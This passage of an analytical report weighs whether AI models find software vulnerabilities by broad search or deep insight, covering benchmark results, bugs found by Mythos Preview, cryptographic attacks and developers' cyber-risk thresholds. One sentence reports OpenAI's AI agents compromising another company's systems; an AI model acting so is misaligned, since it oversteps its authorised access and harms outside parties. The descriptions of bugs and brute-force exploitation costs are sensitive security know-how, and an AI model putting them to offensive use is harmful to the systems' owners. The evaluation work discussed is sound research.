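The HoF-Bench results lie between these two extremes. If every model had a 36% chance of finding any given flaw on each pass, independent of earlier passes, four passes would have found 83% of the flaws. The actual figure was 53%, so each model must have found some flaws easily and others rarely or never. Simecek and colleagues also found that repeated passes of one model were more alike than independent runs would be. The catchability formula therefore overestimates how much repeated passes find.

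A flat curve can still mislead if it covers too few runs. All 80 runs on HoF-Bench missed the same ten flaws, but that doesn't show that the chance of finding each one is practically zero. A flaw with a 3.7% chance of being found on each run would still have a 5% chance of being missed by all 80, and another hundred independent runs would very probably find it.

As a rule of thumb, $k$ independent failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about $3/k$, so lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failed runs. A run in HoF-Bench cost about six cents for the three cheaper models, so 3,000 runs on one flaw would cost roughly $175. That is a small price for evidence about a celebrated find, and the evidence would be much stronger than that from another single-run comparison. Varying the prompt and the model would make the runs more independent.

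### Nested finds

Comparing which flaws each searcher finds is more informative than comparing totals, because it shows whether one searcher's finds include all of another's. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example.

One experiment tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced a vulnerability into programs such as Firefox, V8 and OpenSSL. Each model reviewed each change as if a programmer had just submitted it. The models could read the rest of the code but got no description of the flaw. A judge model with a reference explanation gave credit only when it judged that the reviewing model had explained the actual cause. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, found 148.

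| | GPT-5.6 sol found it | GPT-5.6 sol missed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol found it | 144 | 58 |
| GPT-6 sol missed it | 4 | 59 |

GPT-6 sol missed only four of the flaws that its predecessor found, whereas it would have missed about 35 if the two models' successes had been unrelated. This rules out the possibility that the newer model merely has different strengths, and luck is a poor explanation for a split of 58 to four.

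But nested finds don't by themselves show deep insight, because extra effort produces them too. Ten runs of a model will find nearly everything that one run finds, and more. Yang and colleagues ran each model once per change, so we don't know how many of the 58 flaws GPT-5.6 sol would have found with more attempts.

Spending does not seem to explain the difference, since GPT-6 sol cost about $0.60 per review and GPT-5.6 sol cost $0.74. However, GPT-6 sol wrote about 70% more text per review. It also returned an empty report for 14 of the flaws it missed, compared with 41 for GPT-5.6 sol. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-6 sol reporting uncertain findings that GPT-5.6 sol would have left out.

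The best models from different companies found less nested sets of flaws. Four of them each found about three quarters of the flaws, but each missed some that another found, and three together found about nine in ten. Adding more models helped little. The four weaker models added only one flaw to the top four's total, and all eight together missed 23.

If the eight models had missed flaws independently of one another, the chance that all of them would miss the same flaw, for even one of the 265, would have been only about 5%. All eight missed 23 of the flaws, which shows that the models share blind spots. Adding more models of the same general kind is therefore a poor substitute for a searcher that works differently.

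Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 on these 23 flaws in a harness that Anthropic had designed for security work. It completed 22 of the 23 tasks and found six of the flaws, at roughly ten times the usual cost per review. The same model had missed these flaws before, so the harness and the extra effort made the difference. In each of the six cases, the correct explanation was one of more than a dozen findings in the report.

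The reviews also suggest that once localisation is mostly solved, much of the remaining difficulty is in identifying what the flaw is. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but had explained it wrongly. In one case, a nine-line change to curl left the program holding the address of memory it would later release. All eight models commented on the file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT models described a logic error. A test that gave credit for naming the right file would have counted these misses as finds.

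In a promotional article, AISLE reports finding three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it with Mythos Preview. This is some evidence that Anthropic's search was incomplete, but without knowing how much effort either company spent, we can't say whether Mythos Preview would have found the three with more runs.

### Logic bugs

Testing AISLE's view that the system matters more than the model requires an experiment that varies both. Anthropic published one in December 2026, using logic bugs, which rarely cause a crash. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers took 21 flaws in the database SQLite and three image and compression libraries, all made public between 2016 and 2026. They gave the models the code from before each fix and counted a flaw as found if a model produced an input that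 the old and repaired versions handled differently.

The researchers first compared four methods, all using Claude Mythos 5 and three runs per flaw. In code review, the model reads the code as an agent and tests its guesses. In an informal proof, it tries to argue that the code always obeys its rules and looks for where the argument fails. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs lead a program down each path. The fourth method was fuzzing with the model's help. The researchers tried each method with and without telling the model which rule the software had broken.

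| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The simplest methods worked best. Even the 13 finds listed under symbolic execution came from the model reading the source code, and the symbolic tool confirmed only two of them.

Telling the model the rule increased the number of flaws that code review found from 11 to 20. This directly measures the effect of a hint, and it makes AISLE's OpenBSD result look less impressive, because the prompt in that test named the behaviour behind the flaw. It also suggests that much of the work in finding logic bugs is realising what the software is supposed to do.

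The researchers then kept the method fixed, using code review without the rule, and varied the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 found 13. Changing the model therefore raised the count from one to as many as 15, compared with a rise from zero to 11 when one model switched methods. The model clearly matters for this kind of flaw, contrary to the strongest version of AISLE's argument. But Sonnet 4.5 had only three runs per flaw, too few to show whether it needed more tries or could not have found the others.

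### Training on published fixes

All these experiments use known flaws, so a model may recall a published fix from its training data instead of finding the flaw itself. The Firefox test proposed earlier could have the same problem. Recall can bias the results toward either explanation. If a cheap model recalls a flaw that Mythos Preview discovered, the discovery will look easier than it was, and the experiment will overstate the role of broad search. If a newer model recalls old flaws that were not in its predecessor's training data, it will seem to have gained insight.

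Contamination is unlikely for some of the models in AISLE's first test. DeepSeek R1, for instance, came out in 2025, before the 2026 fix to the FreeBSD flaw that it recognised. HoF-Bench is more exposed because its CVEs were already public, and Simecek and colleagues say they cannot exclude contamination. *Will It Mythos?* used recent flaws but left the models with internet access, so they could have looked the flaws up. The blogger saw no sign that they had.

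Anthropic tested whether the models remembered the 21 logic bugs by asking each model about them without showing it the code. Antipov reports that newer models remembered some of them, so part of the rise from one to 15 may be due to memory. But the models and methods also found 316 other bugs in the old versions of the software. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed. Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to the developers, and no model could have learned those from a published fix.

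Another check is to compare a model's success on flaws fixed before and after the end of its training data. Yang and colleagues could do this for five models. After adjustment, four did several points worse on the later flaws, as expected if memory helped, and GPT-6 sol did slightly better, but all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The check gives no sign that memory explains GPT-6 sol's lead over its predecessor, but it is too imprecise to rule that out.

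The cleanest solution is to use flaws that are still secret. A company with hundreds of confirmed but unpublished vulnerabilities could let an independent evaluator test older models on them before the fixes come out. The code and the models' findings would have to stay private, and the tests would have to avoid delaying the repairs.

### Human experts with the same code

None of these experiments included human reviewers, so they can show that finding a vulnerability didn't require the newest model, but not that a person would have found it.

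The missing experiment would give human experts the same code and budget as the models, and no hints. The experts should know the programming language and the type of software but not the particular flaws. They should receive whole files or subsystems, some with no known flaw, so that they can't assume there is something to find.

It is hard to set an equal budget for models and human experts. In the code-review study, Opus 5.5 cost about 44 cents and took less than a minute and a half per change. At $150 an hour, 44 cents would pay for about 11 seconds of an expert's time. Experts would do very badly on that budget, and the comparison would only confirm that models are cheaper. It would be more useful to record what the experts had found after an hour, a day and a week, and draw the same kind of recovery curve as for the models.

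Even a large study could not show that people would practically never find one specific flaw. If 20 experts each spent a day on it and all failed, an expert's chance of finding it in a day could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the chance was below 1% would take about 300 failed expert-days. Researchers could spread these over a group of flaws instead, for example by having ten experts each spend a day on each of 30 flaws. If nobody found any of them, the average chance of an expert finding a flaw in the group would be below about 1% per day.

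As a control, the study would also need flaws that people originally found in the same projects, with similar severity. If the experts recovered 30% of these and 28% of the flaws that only an AI system had found, the AI system would have been finding ordinary flaws that nobody had got to. If they recovered 30% of the human-found flaws but only 1% of the AI-found ones, the experts would have been capable and had enough time, and the AI system's finds would have been much harder for people to see.

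## Individual findings offered as evidence of insight

Without a study like that, people who credit AI systems with deep insight usually point to individual bugs. In principle, one bug is enough to show deep insight, but the evaluator then has to judge how easy that bug was to catch, usually from an account by the people who found it.

### Three old bugs from the Mythos Preview report

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues described three old bugs in some detail. The model had found each one without human help after an initial prompt.

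The FreeBSD bug is the simplest. Code that authenticates requests to a file-sharing service copies data from the network into a fixed-size block of memory. It checks the length of the data first, but the limit is larger than the space available. A reviewer has to compare the limit with the available space to find the flaw. The bug had been there for 17 years and let an attacker take complete control of the machine. Mythos Preview found it during several hours of scanning hundreds of files. Carlini and colleagues call it "relatively straightforward" and mention no earlier review of the code.

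The FFmpeg bug takes more thought to find. The program divides each video frame into numbered slices. A table records which slice owns each part of the picture, and one special number marks parts that no slice owns yet. A reviewer has to notice the special number and then realise that the slice counter can reach it, because nothing limits the number of slices. When it does, the program treats an empty position as part of a real slice and writes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also turned up several other important vulnerabilities. This one isn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

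FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, but years of fuzzing are weak evidence of how hard the bug was for a person reading the code to find. The bug needs a frame with more than 65,000 slices, and ordinary video has only a handful per frame, so a fuzzer that makes small changes to ordinary files would almost never produce one. Carlini and colleagues say that every human reviewer missed it too, but they don't say how many people had read those lines.

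The OpenBSD bug is the best candidate for insight among the three. It is in 1998 code that tracks which data another computer has received. The code checks one end of a range of numbers but not the other, which is normally harmless. Elsewhere, the code fails if a single message both removes the last entry in a list and adds a new one. A message can do both because the code gives wrong results when it compares numbers that are extremely far apart, and the missing check allows such numbers in. One number can then pass two tests that look incompatible, one requiring it to be low and the other requiring it to be high. Anyone who can connect to the machine can use this to crash it.

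OpenBSD's reputation for security makes it more likely that someone competent had read this code, but as with the other two bugs, there is no public record of who read it or how carefully.

The search took about a thousand runs and also produced several dozen other findings. The model's chance of finding the bug on each run was not necessarily one in a thousand, because the harness assigns each copy of the model a different file to focus on. Perhaps only one run focused on the flawed file. If so, the model succeeded on its only real attempt, which is consistent with any success rate above about 5%. If all thousand runs had the same chance, the rate was probably between 0.003% and 0.6%. Running the model a hundred times on that file alone would show which range is right.

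### Signs of depth

An evaluator can score a finding on several signs of depth without knowing who had looked at the code before. One is the number of separate facts that a searcher has to combine, because differences in skill multiply with each added fact. Suppose one searcher has a 10% chance of noticing each necessary fact and another has a 50% chance. The better searcher is five times as likely to find a flaw that depends on one fact. If the flaw depends on three, their chances are 0.1% and 12.5%, and the weaker searcher needs about 130 attempts to match one attempt by the better one. A modest advantage in skill can therefore look like a different kind of ability, although the weaker searcher could still make up for it with a large enough budget.

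The count depends on how finely one divides the facts, so at least two people should make it independently. It can also exceed the number of facts a person needed to know to fix the bug. A reviewer who insisted that the OpenBSD code check both ends of the range would have removed the vulnerability without knowing the other two facts. Proving that the missing check was dangerous took much more thought than adding it would have.

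Another sign is whether a crash or other automatic signal confirms the flaw. With such a signal, a searcher can try many bad guesses with little effort and keep the one that works. Carlini and colleagues had no false positives in FFmpeg because a memory checker tested every report. They don't have this near-perfect check for logic bugs, but the lack of a signal makes a flaw hard for fuzzers to find, not necessarily for people.

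A new class of flaw would be stronger evidence of insight, because no checklist could have included it. None of the three bugs belongs to a new class. Programmers have known for decades about copying too much data, numbers that wrap around, and special values that collide with real ones. Mozilla also saw no new category among its Firefox bugs.

All of these signs are substitutes for measuring how long experts take to find the flaw when they don't know what or where it is. An evaluator could test the substitutes on flaws that people found, by checking whether flaws that involve more separate facts take blinded experts longer to find.

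| | FreeBSD | FFmpeg | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the code | 17 years | 16 years | 27 years |
| Reported search | Hundreds of files in several hours | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| Facts to combine | One | Two | Three |
| Failure that a tool can detect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New class of flaw | No | No | No |
| Time needed by blinded experts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

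By these measures, the FreeBSD bug shows no sign of depth, which fits with very cheap models being able to recognise it. The OpenBSD bug shows one clear sign of depth, and small models mostly failed on it even with a strong hint.

### Hindsight and selection

A flaw looks much easier to find once somebody has explained it. A competent programmer can follow the OpenBSD bug in a few minutes, because the explanation contains only the three facts that matter. If the file contains 200 facts of the same general kind, there are about 1.3 million ways to choose three of them, and nearly all of those combinations are harmless. This count exaggerates the difficulty, because reviewers don't choose facts at random, but someone reading the explanation doesn't have to choose at all.

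In hindsight, finding a flaw can also seem to have required more insight than it did. The finder's account includes every step of one route to the flaw, and a reader may assume each step was necessary. Someone else might have found it more directly, for example by testing the function with extreme values.

Researchers could measure this bias fairly easily by giving the flawed file to one group of experts without hints, showing a second group the answer, and asking the second group how many people in the first will find the flaw. If the second group predicts 60% and only 10% succeed, opinions formed after seeing a bug are unreliable. Mozilla's engineers judged the Firefox bugs after reading the reports, so their verdict needs this kind of check.

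Selection is a separate problem, because Carlini and colleagues described only a few of their thousands of findings, chosen because they considered them particularly interesting. If one ordinary find in a thousand looks ingenious, 10,000 finds will include about ten that do. A fair comparison would be between these examples and the most ingenious bugs from an equally large collection of human finds.

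The selection may also have left out the best cases. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their report, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and the rest had to stay secret. If subtle flaws take longer to fix, the published examples are less subtle than the typical find.

The same report includes a test that is a better guide to Mythos Preview's average advantage than three chosen bugs. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one run from each of roughly 7,000 starting points, and grades the worst crash that each run produces. In the two mildest grades, Claude Opus 4.6 caused around 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many from the same number of runs. However, the test counts crashes instead of vulnerabilities, and a run of the newer model may cost more.

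For some findings that were still secret, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can check that the two match. A match would prove that Anthropic had the report in April 2026 and hasn't changed it since. But the hash doesn't show how many runs failed, or how many other programs the model searched without finding anything.

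### The seeds behind US elliptic-curve standards

Anthropic's solution to an old puzzle in October 2026 shows how insight and search can mix, though the puzzle did not involve a vulnerability. Much of the internet's security relies on elliptic curves, equations that the US standards agency NIST adopted for digital signatures in 2000. Each curve comes from a published number called a seed, which a hash function scrambles so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness.

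The best lead came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but had forgotten the exact words. So people guessed sentences, hashed them and compared the results with the seeds. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer in 2023 and presented the task as a kind of password cracking. Owen (2026) reports in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that Anthropic employees had also tried to find the joke, without success.

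Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an employee then gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used an ordinary random number generator from a 1990s programming library, and wrote a tool to look for traces of one. According to Owen, Claude noticed that every 32-bit block in some of the seeds began with a zero, which would happen by chance only once in 5,810 cases. This matched a common generator called lrand48, which returns 31 bits at a time.

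Claude then used a standard mathematical technique to work out the generator's internal state and ran the generator backwards. The starting values were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. The whole process took less than half an hour. Valsorda (2026) confirmed the answer in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by rewriting the procedure from scratch. The seed for the most widely used curve was the 1,842nd candidate the generator produced from a starting time on 16 August 1997.

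The insight was to ask what software a programmer of that period would have used to get an arbitrary number. The rest was search and known technique. Anyone with the right guess could have skipped the mathematics. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Producing the first 7,000 candidates for each second would take roughly nine trillion steps, or a few hours on one modern processor. Trying a hundred variations of the guess would take a couple of weeks.

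*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) describes even the guess as a sort of search, "sorta brute force at a higher level of abstraction". On this view, Claude went through possible explanations much as a fuzzer goes through inputs. It could work this way because a correct answer reproduces all 160 bits of a seed and a wrong one fails immediately. That description seems fair, but it would also fit a lot of human insight.

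The false lead is probably the main reason people failed. They had spent their effort on jokes and apparently very little on ordinary random number generators, so the right idea may not have been hard for people to find. If so, this is a version of the neglect claim in which people neglected a hypothesis rather than a file. The employee who left out the joke also gave Claude a better starting point than most human searchers had.

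One could test this by giving the bare question to programmers who have never heard of the puzzle, and to older models with no access to the published answer. If several thought of a clock and a standard generator within a day, Claude's guess needed no special ability. The half-hour figure has the same weakness as the $50 run in OpenBSD, since it leaves out any other old puzzles the model tried and failed to solve.

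### Attacks on cryptographic algorithms

Cryptographic algorithms are a better place to look for deep insight than neglected source files. Experts try to break important algorithms for years before anybody relies on them, and a successful attack can establish a researcher's reputation. Unlike the software flaws discussed so far, a weakness in the mathematics would remain even if programmers had written the code perfectly.

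Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such attacks, both found with Mythos Preview and published in July. One is on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack uses a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that nobody had used before, and it recovers the secret key of a small version of HAWK in under four hours on a large server.

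The other attack is on a version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. It removes a guess among 256 possibilities from an existing attack and runs 200 to 800 times faster. That looks more like a clever refinement than a new approach. Neither attack affects systems in use.

HAWK is stronger evidence of insight than any of the three software bugs, because we know that specialists had examined the scheme and roughly what they failed to notice. But nobody has recorded how much time they spent looking for symmetries of this kind.

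The budgets are also large enough for a fair comparison with people. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost at about $100,000 for each result and the time for HAWK at 60 hours. At $150 an hour, $100,000 would pay for about four months of a cryptographer's work. An evaluator could give that budget to a small team and to a model, and ask both to attack another proposed scheme that nobody has broken. The evaluator would need several schemes, since both sides might fail on any one.

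### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

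This is the strongest recent candidate for deep insight. The algorithms are in use, so cryptographers had presumably studied them before and after their adoption, but nobody had published these weaknesses. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid after a briefing from the US, which largely settles whether the weaknesses are real.

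Describing the findings as new and valid doesn't show how hard they were to find. "New" presumably means new to the agency and to the published literature, and another intelligence service could have known about them and kept quiet. A result can also be valid without being deep. The generator behind the elliptic-curve seeds was new and valid too, but a programmer with the right hunch could have confirmed it in an afternoon.

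The most important missing fact is which algorithms are affected. Thousands of researchers have spent decades attacking some widely used algorithms, while far fewer have studied others. A weakness in a heavily studied algorithm would be extraordinary, but one in a less studied algorithm could be another flaw that survived because few people had looked for it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies have not said whether elliptic curves are affected. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

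It is also unclear how serious the weaknesses are. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day it found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. In cryptography, a weakness can be anything from a practical way to recover secret keys to a speedup of an attack that remains far too slow to use. The AES result, for example, was an 800-fold speedup that changed nothing for people who use AES.

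We also don't know how the work was divided between the researchers and the models. A model that proposes the central idea shows much more insight than one that carries out calculations for an expert who already had it. The companies haven't published the costs, the number of runs or a list of the algorithms that their models failed to weaken. Two successes would be much more impressive if the models attacked only two algorithms than if they attacked two hundred.

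Each company found weaknesses separately, which could be very informative, but it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. If they did, the weaknesses were fairly easy for the best models of 2026 to find, although cryptographers had missed them for as long as the algorithms had been public. That contrast would be good evidence of deep insight relative to people. If the companies found different weaknesses, there may be many more to find, and we can't infer from the lack of overlap how hard any one of them was to find.

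The two searches may not have been fully independent either. Both companies' researchers read the same literature, and the July attacks may have encouraged both to look harder at cryptography. Exact discovery dates would help determine how independent the searches were, but the companies are withholding those along with their methods.

Secrecy is reasonable while much of the internet still uses the affected algorithms, but it needn't prevent an evaluation. A few independent cryptographers with access to the findings could count the separate ideas, check how close earlier papers had come, and report their scores without naming an algorithm. They could also test whether an older model reproduces the result, with and without hints. In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish a hash of their full research records, including failed runs, as Carlini and colleagues did for reports of unpatched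 bugs. The joint statement contains no such hash, so outsiders won't be able to check that a later account matches the records from the time of the discovery.

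## What the evidence means for claims of dangerous capability

A model can be dangerous even if it finds no flaws that people would have missed. An attacker who gets into a hospital's network through a missing length check can do as much damage as one who exploits a flaw that took deep insight to find. Developers and governments need to know how much harm a model would let people do, and distinguishing broad search from deep insight only partly answers that question.

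### What the developers' thresholds measure

OpenAI rates its models against two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The model must be able either to find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or to plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

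Both conditions depend on autonomy and on how well protected the targets are, and neither involves a comparison with people. Even a missing length check counts as a zero-day if nobody has reported it. The word "novel" in the second condition comes closest to requiring insight, but a new combination of familiar steps would presumably count as novel.

OpenAI considers added harm when it decides which safeguards a model needs. For each catastrophe it covers, such as an attack on the financial system, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker would need. A model could reduce all four by finding ordinary flaws cheaply.

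The High threshold also depends on automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, objects that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. The threshold could miss that danger.

Anthropic has no published cyber threshold. The table of thresholds in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy's changelog doesn't mention dropping a cyber threshold after April, so Anthropic seems to have restricted Mythos Preview because of a judgement about that model, not because it met a published threshold. Even the policy's threshold for novel biological weapons requires only that a model be able to substitute for scarce human specialists, not surpass them.

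### Why broad search can be enough

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that, well before the surge, OpenAI attributed its models' growing cyber skills mainly to their ability to work alone for longer, which made brute-force attacks possible. Scores on one set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

A rough calculation suggests that many governments and some criminal groups could afford to find and exploit flaws in hardened systems by brute force. If a system contains ten exploitable flaws and each run of a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any given one, about 1% of runs will find a flaw, and 300 runs will give a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $20 a run, roughly the cost per run of the OpenBSD search, 300 runs cost $6,000. Searching twenty such systems would cost $120,000. If the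 model can exploit only a tenth of the flaws it finds, the cost rises to about $1.2 million.

The model would meet OpenAI's first condition if it produced working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help, even though a good human reviewer might have found every one of those flaws.

GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, may have reached that rating partly in this way. OpenAI's staff set it to work on a browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The staff then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

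Astra could use up to 64 subagents, or helper copies, at once, so the browser attack may have taken as many as 2,600 agent-hours. Some of the steps may have required real insight, but OpenAI is withholding the details while the flaws may remain unpatched. The rating doesn't depend on those details.

A large number of findings, by contrast, may meet neither condition. The flaws may be mild, hard to exploit or in poorly protected programs, and people may have done much of the work. The security lab Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and some of Astra's attacks used zero-days in browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

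That result also makes the Critical rating less clear-cut than it sounds. OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, while its threshold requires "many". The company also had evidence from benchmarks, and it had good reason not to wait for certainty. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), from early August, said only that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that it also slowed training, partly because of a separate incident in which its AI agents compromised another company's systems.

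A Critical rating doesn't prevent a model's release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release on 3 September, with stronger safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

### Whether Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview

Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview doesn't depend on the model having deep insight. The model turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits far more often than its predecessor did. An attacker could have used that skill immediately, while defenders need time to repair software and users need time to install the repairs. Giving defenders the model first lets them remove flaws before attackers can search for them with the same tool.

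Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute support the concern about attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached the spending limit, so a larger budget would probably have helped.

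The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that the tests could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Sceptics object first to what Anthropic left out. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, Bruce Schneier and David Lie compare the announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic reported that its hired reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but it didn't report how often the model flagged sound code before its output was filtered. If the model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them. Independent firms later confirmed about nine in ten of the findings they checked, but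 that figure excludes any false alarms the harness had already thrown out.

Schneier and Lie also point to AISLE's success with cheaper models on some of the same flaws. If those models were already close to Mythos Preview in ability, withholding it deprives attackers of little. Other sceptics similarly point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its release brought no catastrophe.

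Part of that comparison comes from confusing two versions of the model. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably better. It completed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time.

Epoch AI's position lies between the other two. It estimates that the April version of Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). It puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at discovering vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

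Better exploit development increases the danger even if attackers find no new flaws. Suppose an attacker knows of 200 flaws and can exploit 1% of them, or two. If a new model raises the share to 40%, the attacker can exploit 80. The evidence on exploits therefore supports the restriction better than the thousands of discoveries that got most of the attention.

The sceptics are right that outsiders lacked the figures to judge Anthropic's decision. But if, as they argue, cheap models let anyone with a modest budget find these flaws, the danger is already widespread and restricting one model does less to contain it. AISLE also gave the models the flawed code, and its tests provided little evidence about exploits, so the results cast much more doubt on Anthropic's claim about discovery than on its reasons for caution.

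Schneier and Lie raise another danger that a count of findings would not show. They expect Mythos Preview to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the missing expertise and use the model for the rest, even if neither could carry out the attack alone.

### How many flaws attackers have left

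More discovery can help attackers or defenders, depending on whose flaws it uncovers. Suppose an attacker secretly holds $A$ flaws, and defenders find and repair a share $c$ of them. The attacker is left with

$$S = A(1-c).$$

The share $c$ is the rediscovery rate for the attacker's flaws. If the two sides search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, $c$ equals the share of all flaws that defenders find. If both sides use the same model, $c$ can be much higher, because the model tends to lead them to the same places. The table starts with an attacker who holds 100 flaws.

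| Defenders' search | Share of the attacker's flaws found | Flaws the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, finds 10% of all flaws | 10% | 90 |
| Independent, finds 80% of all flaws | 80% | 20 |
| Uses the same model as the attacker | 95% | 5 |
| Cannot find this attacker's kind of flaw | 0% | 100 |

The last row shows where deep insight matters for security. If only the attacker can find ten of the 100 flaws, and defenders find 95% of the other 90, about 14 or 15 remain, including those ten. Flaws that only the attacker can find can therefore make up most of what remains after a thorough broad search, even when they are a small share of the total.

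It also matters who gets a better model first. In the code-review experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 sol found 202 flaws, including 144 of the 148 that its predecessor had found. If defenders have the newer model and the attacker has the older one, the defenders miss only 4 of the attacker's 148 flaws, or about 3%. If they swap models, the defenders miss 58 of the attacker's 202 flaws, or about 29%. These figures come from single runs on code that always contained a flaw, so real campaigns would go less smoothly. But they show why a head start for defenders can be valuable even when the newer model mostly finds what more searching would have found.

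The calculation assumes that defenders repair what they find. By early November, maintainers had fixed only about 5% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly. If defenders find 80 of an attacker's 100 flaws but have fixed only 5% of those 80, the attacker still has 96. Maintainers had fixed about a quarter of the flaws in reports that a security firm checked first, and that rate would leave the attacker with 80. At this stage, speeding up repairs may take more flaws away from attackers than using a model that finds more of them.

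The attacker's stock of flaws grows again whenever programmers introduce new ones or attackers get a better model. Defenders can reduce the number of new flaws that reach users by searching new code before they release it.

### Whether Mythos Preview found most of the severe flaws

How much attackers could gain from future models depends on how many severe flaws are left. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. If that is right, the outlook for defenders is fairly good. For example, if 10,000 discovered flaws were 75% of the total, about 3,300 would remain, and no later model could find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos Preview did.

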